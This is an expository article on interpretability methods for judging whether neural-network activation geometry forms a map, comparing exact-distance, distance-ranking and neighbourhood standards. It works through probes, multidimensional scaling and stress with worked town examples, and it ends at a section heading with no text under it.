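# Exact distances, distance rankings and neighbourhoods as standards for calling network geometry a map

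## Activations, distances and coordinate probes

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers often treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the inputs are names of cities, the points for nearby cities sometimes lie near one another, and people describe the network as containing a map. They have made similar claims about dates and positions in board games. There is no convention for how closely the points must match the geography to count as a map. The claim can mean that distances between points are proportional to distances on the ground. A weaker version says only that longer distances on the ground go with longer distances between points. A still weaker one says only that each city has the same nearest neighbours among the points as it does on the ground.

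Researchers were interpreting networks' internal states geometrically before today's language models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work on a small recurrent network. Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, and followed the network's states as it processed a sentence word by word. Probing, in which a researcher fits a simple model to predict some property from the internal states, flourished between 2016 and 2019.

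### Activation vectors and the table of distances

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector that came in:

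x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one input is the activation vector. In Llama-2, a family of open models Meta released in 2023, the vector has 4,096 entries in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. A place name often spans several tokens, and researchers then usually take the vector at the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole name.

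Now suppose that four towns, A, B, C and D, lie on a straight road at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres. The distances between them fill a small table:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

These are the target distances, measured in the world. All six (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7) are different, so their ranking has no ties. A researcher who runs the four names through a network gets four activation vectors, and measuring the distance between each pair gives a second table of the same shape. The researcher can then compare the two tables to see whether the network's layout matches the road.

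Neuroscientists call such a table a representational dissimilarity matrix. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, point out that it leaves out the roles of individual neurons. This is its main advantage, because it lets a researcher compare a brain with a model, or a 4,096-dimensional space with a one-dimensional road. Its drawback is size, because n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four towns give six distances, and 39,585 places give about 783 million.

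The usual distance is Euclidean, the length of the straight line between two points. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors. Many studies of language models instead use cosine distance, 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖ ‖v‖), which depends only on the angle between the vectors u and v at the origin. One reason to prefer it, given in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), is that vectors tend to grow longer with depth as the residual stream accumulates outputs, and their length does not affect the angle between them.

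For maps, though, cosine distance can discard the layout being studied. If the four towns sit at 0, 1, 3 and 7 along a single direction from the origin, their Euclidean distances match the road exactly. But the cosine distance between any two of B, C and D is zero, because all three point the same way, and it is undefined for A, which sits at the origin. Adding the same vector to every point can also change the cosine distances, but not the Euclidean ones. Euclidean distance therefore looks like the better default here.

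Neither cosine similarity nor Euclidean distance is reliable without a check of the raw activations. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all small by present standards. They found that between one and five dimensions often dominated cosine similarity in the later layers, and they reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. When they removed a single dimension from one late layer of BERT, the resulting cosine similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the original ones. The dominant dimensions were not the ones that most influenced the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel suggest standardising the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

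This matters much more in some newer models than in others. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in similar models one or two principal components can hold 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B the largest values are around 30 to 40, and the same share of variance takes hundreds of components. Standardising changes the distances being tested, so a study that reports a match between tables needs to state whether it standardised the activations.

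### How a coordinate probe works

A coordinate probe is a regression, usually linear, that predicts coordinates from activation vectors. For positions on a grid, *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard form of the prediction as Wh + b, where h is the activation vector, W holds one row of weights for each coordinate, and b is a pair of constants. A researcher finds the weights by minimising the squared error of the predictions on a few thousand items with known positions. Ridge regression, the common variant, adds a penalty λ‖W‖² on large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training items.

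The danger of such accidents is real. With four towns and 4,096 numbers per town, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the four positions exactly, and another set would reproduce four wrong ones. So researchers score a probe on held-out items, which played no part in the fitting. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true coordinate, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. As Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, notes, predicting the mean every time scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that gets a negative number. Say that a probe fitted on other towns along the road puts A, B, C and D at 1, 1, 3 and 6 kilometres. The squared errors add up to 2, the squared deviations from the mean of 2.75 add up to 28.75, and R² is 0.93. That is a high score for a layout in which A and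 B coincide.

A good held-out score shows that the information is present in a simple format. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that linear readouts appeal to neuroscientists because a single downstream neuron could perform the same operation. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

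*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known attempt to extract a literal map in this way. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets, three of places and three of dated items. The world places came from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and each needed at least 5,000 page views over three years, as a rough check that a language model could have learned about it. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines ran in the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, saved the last token's activation vector at every layer, and fitted ridge probes.

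The scores need a baseline because a name can itself reveal a location. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same targets from the spelling of the names alone, using counts of two- to four-letter sequences and no language model. The table compares this spelling baseline with the original held-out scores, which are for linear probes 60% of the way through the layers.

| Dataset | Items | Target | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | R², spelling alone |
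|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

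The world and US results hold up against the spelling baseline. Spelling accounts for a good part of the raw score, but the probes recover 63 to 77% of what it leaves unexplained. The New York result does not hold up, because the 70B model's score is within the uncertainty of the baseline, and the place names contain borough names and numbers that would help any predictor. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken that model's lead on New York as a hint that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities.

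City-scale knowledge looks thin in some newer open models too. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave three of them coordinates in Los Angeles and London and had them describe the spot. Before fine-tuning, two of the three did worse than descriptions picked at random, and the third did only slightly better. (That task runs from coordinates to words, so it is a loose parallel to probing.)

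Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely helped. For world places in the 70B model, R² rose from 0.911 to 0.926, but for New York it fell. Adding a prompt that asked for the location made almost no difference, though putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores.

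Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the most serious doubt about their own result. Suppose the network has only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could give each feature two weights, the country's latitude and its longitude, and produce a decent world map with every place at the centre of its country. All the geography would then come from the probe's training labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probes with one whole country left out at a time. They measured proximity error, the share of all predicted points that lie closer to an item's true position than its own prediction does. Chance gives 0.5. In the 70B model, the average error for world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when their country was left out. For historical figures, with a whole century left out, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to place the missing countries in the right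 direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model represents relative position and that the probe memorises the conversion into degrees. They called the evidence weak because a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions larger than countries could produce the same pattern.

They found similar evidence when they fitted probes on only the first few principal components of the activations and gradually added more. The rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose much faster than R², so the probes could recover the north-south order of places with far fewer components than they needed to predict exact latitudes. The order of single coordinates is different from the order of distances, but this result suggests that exact values may be the wrong measure of what the network has learned.

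### Why a probe and a distance table can differ

The two methods can give very different results on the yes-or-no features. If the country features have equal length and lie at right angles, every country is equally far from every other, so Belgium is no closer to the Netherlands than to New Zealand. The distance table then contains no geographic information about how the countries relate, but the probe still recovers the map.

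The reason is that a probe can give zero weight to most of the activation space, while a distance adds up differences over all of it. For example, each of the four towns could have two numbers, its position in kilometres and a second number that is 20 if the town has a harbour and 0 if it doesn't. If B and D have harbours, a probe that puts all its weight on the first number still recovers every position perfectly. But the distance from A to B is now about 20 and the distance from A to C is 3, so C is wrongly A's nearest neighbour.

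Trained networks do have this kind of imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complex, and made no errors on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%, although the network used both for the same kind of decision. Distances in that layer therefore mostly reflect the simple feature. Fitting a probe tests whether the target coordinates can be recovered from some part of the activations, while comparing distances tests whether those coordinates dominate the overall layout.

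Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, observe that shifting or rotating all the activation vectors leaves the accuracy of a ridge probe with an intercept unchanged. Both operations also preserve Euclidean distances. Stretching one dimension a hundredfold may change the distances drastically, but an unpenalised linear probe can make the same predictions with the corresponding weight divided by a hundred.

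When years lie along a curve, the straight-line distance between two distant years also understates their separation, because the line cuts across the bend. This is true even where a probe finds a direction along which the years increase steadily. Modell re-examined the Llama-2 place and date data and found that release dates lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes curved lines for historical time and curved sheets for geography across several kinds of language model.

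### Three levels of resemblance

These distortions do different amounts of damage, and the three levels of resemblance sort them by what they leave standing.

| Level | What must hold | Changes that leave it intact |
|---|---|---|
| Metric preservation | Activation distances equal target distances up to one common scale factor | Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling |
| Ordinal preservation | Whenever one target distance exceeds another, so does the matching activation distance | Any change of the distances that keeps their order |
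| Neighbourhood preservation | Each item keeps the same k nearest neighbours | Stretching and bending, as long as nobody's k nearest neighbours change |

On the road, activation distances of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 35 would satisfy metric preservation, with a scale factor of 5. Suppose instead that the layout in activation space turns a right angle at B and another at C, each time into a new dimension, and that the stretches between towns have lengths of 1, √2 and 2. Every activation distance is now the square root of the road distance: 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2, 2.45 and 2.65. No single scale factor fits, but the distances are in the same order as the road distances, so the layout has ordinal preservation.

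For the neighbourhood level, let k = 1. On the road, A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is A, C's is B, and D's is C. If the network places the towns at 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a line, all four keep their nearest neighbour, but the distance ranking changes. C is closer to A than to D on the road, but in the network it is 5 from A and only 4 from D.

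## Preserving exact distances

Metric preservation is the strictest of the three levels. With d(i, j) for the target distance between items i and j, a(i, j) for the matching activation distance and c for the common scale factor, it requires

a(i, j) = c · d(i, j) for every pair of items.

Mathematicians call a map that preserves distances an isometry. The textbook definition requires every distance to stay the same, but Linial, in *Finite Metric Spaces*, allows the map to multiply all distances by any constant c. Linial's convention suits networks because activations have no natural unit.

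If the target items are themselves points in flat space, such as towns on a plane, an isometry in this sense is the same thing as a similarity transformation:

x → c·xQ + t

Here x is a point's list of coordinates, Q is a matrix that rotates or reflects, and t is a shift. A network that preserved distances exactly would therefore contain a scale model of the towns, possibly turned, mirrored or moved.

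No trained network will meet this standard perfectly, so researchers need a measure of how far a layout misses. Linial's is distortion, the largest stretch divided by the smallest:

distortion = max a(i, j)/d(i, j) ÷ min a(i, j)/d(i, j)

An isometry has a distortion of 1. When the network places the four towns at 0, 2, 5 and 9, it doubles the distance from A to B and leaves the distance from C to D unchanged, so the distortion is 2. Because distortion depends on the two most extreme pairs, a single pair of close neighbours with very different activation vectors can make it enormous, even among 783 million pairs of places.

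For some targets a distortion of 1 is impossible. Suppose three villages each lie 1 kilometre from a junction, on separate roads, so that any two are 2 kilometres apart by road. In flat space the junction would have to be midway between every pair. All four points would then lie on one line, where three villages can't all be 2 kilometres from one another. The best flat layout puts the roads at 120 degrees and has a distortion of about 1.15. Flat space can't exactly reproduce distances over the surface of a globe either. A study that compares straight-line activation distances with road or great-circle distances therefore sets a standard that no network could meet.

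### Classical multidimensional scaling

Classical multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into coordinates, and it also reveals whether the table fits flat space at all. De las Heras Santos, Falcó and Muñoz Almaraz (2026), in *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms*, credit the underlying criterion to Young, Householder and Schoenberg and the procedure to Torgerson. It has four steps:

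1. Square every distance in the table.
2. Double-centre the result. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. In matrix form, B = −½ J D⁽²⁾ J, where D⁽²⁾ holds the squared distances and J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of B, which are the directions that B only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalues, which are the stretch factors.
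4. Multiply each eigenvector that has a positive eigenvalue by the square root of that eigenvalue. Its entries are the items' coordinates along one axis.

The procedure works because the squared distance between two points equals x·x + y·y − 2x·y. Double-centring removes the first two terms and leaves the products x·y, measured from the centre of the layout. On the road, the entry for A and B is −½(1 − 14.75 − 10.25 + 14.375), or 4.8125, which is the product of their positions relative to the mean, −2.75 and −1.75. *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited* (Mardia and Riley, 2021) shows that points on a line produce a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the sum of the squared distances divided by n. For the four towns, this eigenvalue is 28.75, and the recovered coordinates are −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25, which are the original positions shifted so that their mean is zero.

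A layout needs as many dimensions as it has positive eigenvalues. The right-angled layout, in which every distance is the square root of the road distance, has three, 4.20, 1.13 and 0.42. The network therefore spreads a one-dimensional road over three dimensions, with 73% of the variation along the main axis. The extra eigenvalues can come from bends in the road or from unrelated information, such as which towns have harbours, and a researcher can't tell which from their sizes alone.

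A negative eigenvalue means that no arrangement of points in flat space has the distances in the table. The junction and its three villages give eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and −0.25. Straight-line distances between activation vectors can produce a negative eigenvalue only through rounding error, because the vectors are already points in flat space with those distances. Any other negative eigenvalue comes from the target distances, cosine distances, or distances measured along a curve or surface.

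Mardia and Riley illustrate the distortion with journey times between five railway stations in Yorkshire. Headingley to York takes 71 minutes, although Headingley to Leeds takes 23 and Leeds to York 31. The eigenvalues are 3210, 1439, 61, 0 and −964, and a two-dimensional map uses only the first two. Dropping the 61 shrinks the distance between Headingley and Horsforth from 11 to 7.1, while dropping the −964 increases the distance between Leeds and York from 31 to 45.5.

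Keeping more dimensions doesn't always preserve distances better. Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and Raichel (2021), in *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?*, proved that when many eigenvalues are negative, the error falls and then rises as dimensions are added. Negative eigenvalues aren't always noise. *Multi-Dimensional Scaling on Groups* (2018) treats them as information about curved spaces and subtracts their contribution when computing distances.

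### Procrustes alignment

If both layouts have coordinates, a researcher can lay one on top of the other. Procrustes alignment centres both layouts at the origin, scales them to the same overall size, and finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises the squared gaps between matching points:

minimise ‖X − YQ‖²

X holds the target coordinates, one row per item, and Y holds the activation vectors, with columns of zeros added to whichever has fewer columns. *Rotate2Think* (2026) credits the exact solution to Schönemann in 1966. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into two rotations and a stretch. Applied to YᵀX, it gives YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, and the best Q is UVᵀ.

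The gaps that remain are called the residual, and researchers scale it in different ways. For example, *Geometric Stability* (2026) divides it by the combined size of the two layouts and subtracts the result from 1. The table below compares three layouts of the four towns using a simpler measure, the share of the target's variation that the layout does not reproduce at the best scale. In the third layout, every activation distance is the road distance plus 10, an arrangement that is possible in three dimensions.

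| Layout | Ranking of distances | Distortion | Pearson correlation of distances | Procrustes residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a line at 0, 2, 5 and 9 | Broken | 2.0 | 0.96 | 2% |
| Right-angled, with square-root distances | Kept | 2.6 | 0.99 | 27% |
| Road distances plus 10 | Kept | 4.5 | 1.00 | 45% |

The first layout scores best on both distortion and the Procrustes residual, although it is the only one that breaks the ranking of distances. It scores worst on Pearson correlation, the score that network studies report most often, while the layout with the worst distortion scores best. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of distances follow any straight line, but isometry requires a line through the origin. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence of isometry without a plot of one set of distances against the other. Large separations dominate the Procrustes residual,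 so it increases very little when the first layout puts A and B twice as far apart as they should be.

### Straight lines and distances along the curve

Now suppose a network reproduces the road to scale but bends it at a right angle at B and again at C, each time into a new dimension. Every distance along the road is still exact, but the straight-line distance from A to D is 4.58 instead of 7, a distortion of 1.53. Whether the activations preserve exact distances therefore depends on which distance the researcher uses.

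*Curveball Steering* (2026) measures this effect by dividing the on-manifold distance between two activation vectors by the straight-line distance. The ratio is 1 in a flat space and π/2, or about 1.57, for the two ends of a semicircle.

Both distances are defensible. A network's layers operate on the vectors themselves, and the straight-line distance can be computed without guessing where the curve runs. But the straight line between 1910 and 1990 may pass through activations that correspond to no year, in which case its length has no clear meaning in terms of time. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach and measures a path by how much the network's output changes along it.

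Researchers have only scattered points, so they have to estimate on-manifold distances. The usual method comes from Isomap, which Tenenbaum introduced in *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations*. It links each point to its near neighbours, either all those within some radius or the k nearest, and gives each link its straight-line length. The shortest route between two points through these links approximates their distance along the manifold. Isomap then applies classical multidimensional scaling to the resulting table of distances.

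If k or the radius is too small, the graph falls into disconnected pieces. If it is too large, a single link can jump across a bend and shorten the route between many pairs of nodes. *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2021) suggests using the smallest radius that keeps the graph connected.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of distance can matter. The paper is mainly about steering a model along curved paths, but it also compares distances among activations with distances among the model's output probabilities. The researchers fitted one smooth curve to the activations and another to the output probabilities. They measured output distances along the curve, and activation distances both along the curve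 and in a straight line. The first four rows come from Llama 3.1 8B, and the last from a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley.

| Task | Correlation, activation distances along the curve | Correlation, straight-line activation distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Position of the car | 0.99 | 0.06 |

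The curve for the car folds back on itself, so distant positions can have nearly identical activation vectors, which makes the straight-line distances almost useless. The figures for distances along the curve are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because Wurgaft and colleagues used the known order of the items to fit their curves, and distances along two curves with the same order tend to correlate well even if the spacing differs. The figures also compare a network's activations with its own outputs, so they don't show whether either matches distances in the world.

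### Colours, dates and years

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) tests that match directly and gives a theory of why it might occur. The paper defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The feature "year" could be the interval from 1900 to 1999 with distance |x − y|, and "date" could be a circle of 365 days on which 31 December is next to 1 January. A simple present-or-absent feature is a set with only one value.

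Their theory rests on two hypotheses about the map φ that takes a feature's value z to a vector of length 1:

- **Continuous correspondence:** φ is continuous and one-to-one. For the closed and bounded sets they consider, this makes φ a homeomorphism, so a circle of dates becomes some kind of loop.
- **Cosine similarity reflects distance:** for values closer together than some small distance, the cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) equals g(d(z, z′)²), where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

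Together these imply that a path through the feature's values and the matching path through activation space have proportional lengths:

L(activation path) = √(−2g′(0)) · L(feature path)

The proof cuts the path into tiny steps. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. Over a tiny step, the cosine similarity is close to 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance is close to −2g′(0)d² and the step's length is close to √(−2g′(0)) · d. The constant √(−2g′(0)) is the same for every step, so the total lengths are also proportional, and the approximation error vanishes as the steps shrink. On a circle of radius 1, the cosine similarity is cos(d), so g′(0) is −½ and the constant is 1, as it should be.

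Whiteley and colleagues had already proved a more general version, for points recovered from a table of similarities. The newer theorem adds a condition that researchers can test on language models while knowing very little about g. Most importantly, the condition requires g to be the same everywhere. If a network places consecutive years farther apart in the 1990s than in the 1900s, the cosine hypothesis fails for calendar time, even if the years are still in perfect order.

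Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours, dates and years. They used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which returns vectors with 3,072 entries, to embed colour names from a large online survey and the dates of the year. For years, they took activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and isolated the part concerning years with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many rarely active components. In all three cases, they estimated on-manifold distances from a nearest-neighbour graph.

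| Feature | Target distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | Angle around the colour wheel | Isometry weakly plausible |
| Dates | Days around a 365-day circle | Isometry plausible, Pearson 0.97 |
| Years | Calendar years | Isometry rejected |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Isometry plausible, Pearson 0.99 |

Modell and colleagues ranked the years by their distance along the curve from 1900, and the ranking matched the true order almost perfectly (Kendall rank correlation 0.97, Spearman over 0.99). But the distances did not follow a straight line when plotted against calendar time, because recent years were too far apart. The plot became nearly straight when they measured time on a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

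The plot is more informative here than the coefficient. Even if the years lay exactly on the logarithmic scale, their distances would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.93 with calendar distances, so a study that reported only that number could easily have concluded that the timeline preserved calendar distances.

Another reason for caution about the positive results is that the embeddings looked isometric to a simple circle only after Modell and colleagues projected them onto a few principal components. The discarded components often had clear structure of their own, so the full distance table doesn't match the circle. Modell and colleagues also warn that short circuits in the neighbour graph can cause huge errors, and that researchers often have to prune links by hand.

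### Choosing the target distance afterwards

One objection to the result about years is that Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale, which fit, after seeing calendar time fail. If researchers may keep changing the target until it fits, isometry becomes very easy to achieve.

Any curve of finite length that doesn't cross itself is isometric to a straight line. If each point is labelled with its distance from one end, measured along the curve, the on-manifold distance between two points is exactly the difference between their labels. The proof by Modell and colleagues uses this relabelling as a technical step. Some rescaled version of time would therefore have matched GPT-2's years perfectly, however it had spaced them. When the choice of target is unrestricted, isometry along a curve shows only the order of the items, which the rank correlations had already established.

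The objection is weaker against log(2019 − year) than against an arbitrary relabelling. Once the overall position and scale are set, a free relabelling of a hundred years has 98 adjustable numbers. The logarithmic formula has one, and Modell and colleagues took its value from the model's release date. Still, they had many simple formulas to choose from, and others that give recent years more room might have fitted nearly as well. The objection is also weaker for surfaces. No relabelling can make a piece of a sphere isometric to a flat sheet, so the claim that a network's geography is flat could fail whatever labels a researcher picked.

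The best reply is to fix the target distance beforehand, or to test it on data that weren't used to choose it. The logarithmic scale can be tested this way. If it also holds for earlier dates, the stretch of GPT-2's curve from 1800 to 1900 should be about a third as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1999, whereas calendar time would make them almost equal. The same formula should also work for a model released in 2024, with 2024 in place of 2019. Passing these tests would be much better evidence than the original fit.

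Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, come closer to this standard. They listed seven target distances, including a line, a logarithmic line, a circle and a set of separate clusters. For each one they fitted a linear projection of the activations to three dimensions on some of the items, and then scored it on held-out items by its stress:

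S = Σ(projected distance − target distance)² / Σ(target distance)²

Dates fitted a circle best in most models, and durations fitted a logarithmic line best. When the prompt included a question about who was born in a given season, the same dates formed clusters instead. The method can also show a poor fit when it should. When the labels were shuffled, −log S (higher is better) for durations in Llama-3.2-3B fell from 2.17 to 0.47.

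Even so, the competing shapes often scored so closely that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. They also caution that the logarithmic result may come from their duration labels, which were spaced logarithmically. Their projection, like a coordinate probe, can discard most of the activation space, so low stress is a weaker finding than a match across the whole distance table.

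## Preserving the ranking of distances

Ordinal preservation keeps the comparisons between distances and gives up the common scale factor:

if d(i, j) > d(k, l), then a(i, j) > a(k, l).

When all the target distances differ, ordinal preservation means that a(i, j) = f(d(i, j)) for some increasing function f. Researchers don't need to know f, which avoids part of the difficulty with GPT-2's years, where Modell and colleagues settled on a logarithmic scale after calendar time had failed. But the same f has to work for every pair, so points can be in perfect order and still fail the standard. On the scale log(2019 − year), for example, the distance from 1998 to 1999 is greater than the distance from 1900 to 1905. No increasing function of calendar distance can make one year longer than five, so the scale doesn't preserve the ranking of calendar distances.

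A layout can sometimes preserve the ranking of distances perfectly even when it can't reproduce the distances exactly. The best flat layout of the junction and its three villages puts the villages 1.73 kilometres apart instead of 2, but each village is still closer to the junction than to the other villages.

### Building a layout from ranks alone

Psychologists developed the tools for this level because their data often had no trustworthy scale. If people confuse two Morse code signals often, the signals are presumably similar, but twice as many confusions need not mean half the distance. Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) described a program that recovers a configuration of points when the only data are some unknown, fixed monotonic function of the distances between them.

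Meulman explains in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* that before Shepard, researchers worked in two stages. They assumed a formula that turned similarities into distances, and then applied Torgerson's classical scaling. Shepard, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, merged the stages. His program moved the points around until the ranking of their distances was as close as possible to the reverse of the ranking of similarities, and it looked for the fewest dimensions in which this worked. A perfect ranking of n items is always possible in n − 1 dimensions, so the difficulty was using fewer dimensions while preserving the ranking. The process first converged on 17 March 1961.

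Departures from the right order were not central to Shepard's procedure. According to Meulman, this inspired Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal to treat scaling as a problem of statistical fitting. In *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, Kruskal (1964) objected that most earlier approaches had left vague how distances and dissimilarities should correspond. He made a monotonic relationship between them the hypothesis, defined a score for the fit, and looked for the layout with the best score.

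### Reading a Shepard diagram

A Shepard diagram plots one dot per pair of items, with target distance on the horizontal axis and activation distance on the vertical axis. The table lists the dots for three layouts of the four towns.

| Pair | Road distance | Towns at 0, 2, 5 and 9 | Square-root distances | Road distances plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| B–C | 2 | 3 | 1.41 | 12 |
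| A–C | 3 | 5 | 1.73 | 13 |
| C–D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| B–D | 6 | 7 | 2.45 | 16 |
| A–D | 7 | 9 | 2.65 | 17 |

Metric preservation would put all six dots on a straight line through the origin, with the scale factor as its slope. The dots for the square-root layout rise throughout but follow a curve, so that layout has only ordinal preservation. The last column also has only ordinal preservation, because its dots lie on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 10 instead of 0. Ordinal preservation fails if the dots drop, as they do from 5 to 4 between the third and fourth pairs in the layout at 0, 2, 5 and 9. It also fails if they stay level, because the network then gives two different target distances the same activation distance.

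Real diagrams contain thousands or millions of dots, which usually form a band instead of a curve. The thickness of the band matters as much as its direction. Suppose pairs of cities 500 kilometres apart have activation distances anywhere from 10 to 20, and pairs 600 kilometres apart have activation distances from 11 to 21. The average rises, but in a great many individual comparisons the pair that is closer on the ground has the larger activation distance, which a line drawn through the averages does not show.

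### Monotone regression and stress

Kruskal's score compares the activation distances with a sequence â, which is found by monotone regression. Of all sequences that never decrease as the target distance grows, â is the closest to the activation distances in total squared error. The procedure goes through the pairs in order of target distance, and wherever a value is lower than the one before it, it replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the value before it, the procedure merges those too, and so on.

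For the towns at 0, 2, 5 and 9, the activation distances in road order are 2, 3, 5, 4, 7 and 9. The 5 and the 4 are out of order, so both become 4.5. Kruskal's stress is then

stress = √( Σ(a − â)² / Σa² )

The squared gaps add up to 0.5 and the squared distances to 184, which gives a stress of 0.05. The other two layouts have a stress of 0. Tiblias and colleagues used "stress" for a stricter measure, which compares distances with the target values themselves and so penalises any difference in scale.

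To build a layout, a program alternates between monotone regression and small movements of the points that reduce the stress. Testing a network takes only one regression, because the activation vectors already exist. In 1968 Louis Guttman proposed a different standard, which Meulman summarises as rearranging the existing distances into the right order instead of averaging them. On the same layout, Guttman's method would swap the 5 and the 4, giving a total squared gap of 2.

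Stress has a serious weakness as a test of networks. Monotone regression allows flat stretches, so a layout in which all distances are equal has a stress of 0 against any target. A network that represented each country only by its own yes-or-no feature would get this perfect score. Random layouts in high-dimensional spaces come close to it. If each vector consists of 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers, the distances between vectors vary by only about 1%, so a random layout has a stress of about 0.01. That is better than the 0.05 of the road layout with one comparison out of order. A common variant of stress divides by the squared deviations of the distances from their mean. It gives the road layout 0.12 and a large random layout a value near 1, so the road layout scores better.

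### Correlating the ranks

Most network studies skip the regression and correlate the ranks of the two sets of distances. Neuroscientists call the general procedure representational similarity analysis. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's takes every pair of distances, checks whether both tables order them the same way, and computes

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

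when there are no ties. Six distances allow 15 comparisons. The layout at 0, 2, 5 and 9 gets one of them wrong, so Kendall's τ is 13/15, or 0.87, and Spearman's coefficient is 0.94. Both coefficients equal 1 for the square-root layout and for the road distances plus 10.

Using Pearson and Spearman correlations together is an unreliable way to tell the levels apart, because the square-root layout and the road distances plus 10 are merely ordinal and still have Pearson correlations of 0.99 and 1. Manir and Oates (2025) use the two coefficients this way in *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation*, for a network trained to mark the squares on the shortest path through a 10-by-10 maze. They take two high coefficients as a sign of a metrically faithful map, a high Spearman with a low Pearson as a sign of a merely ordinal one, and two low coefficients as a sign that there is no map.

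The maze result is also weak evidence that the network built a map, whichever coefficient is used. Manir and Oates included each square's coordinates in the network's input and measured distances in its first layer. A layer that simply passed its input along would be expected to show some resemblance to the maze.

### Why the usual significance test fails

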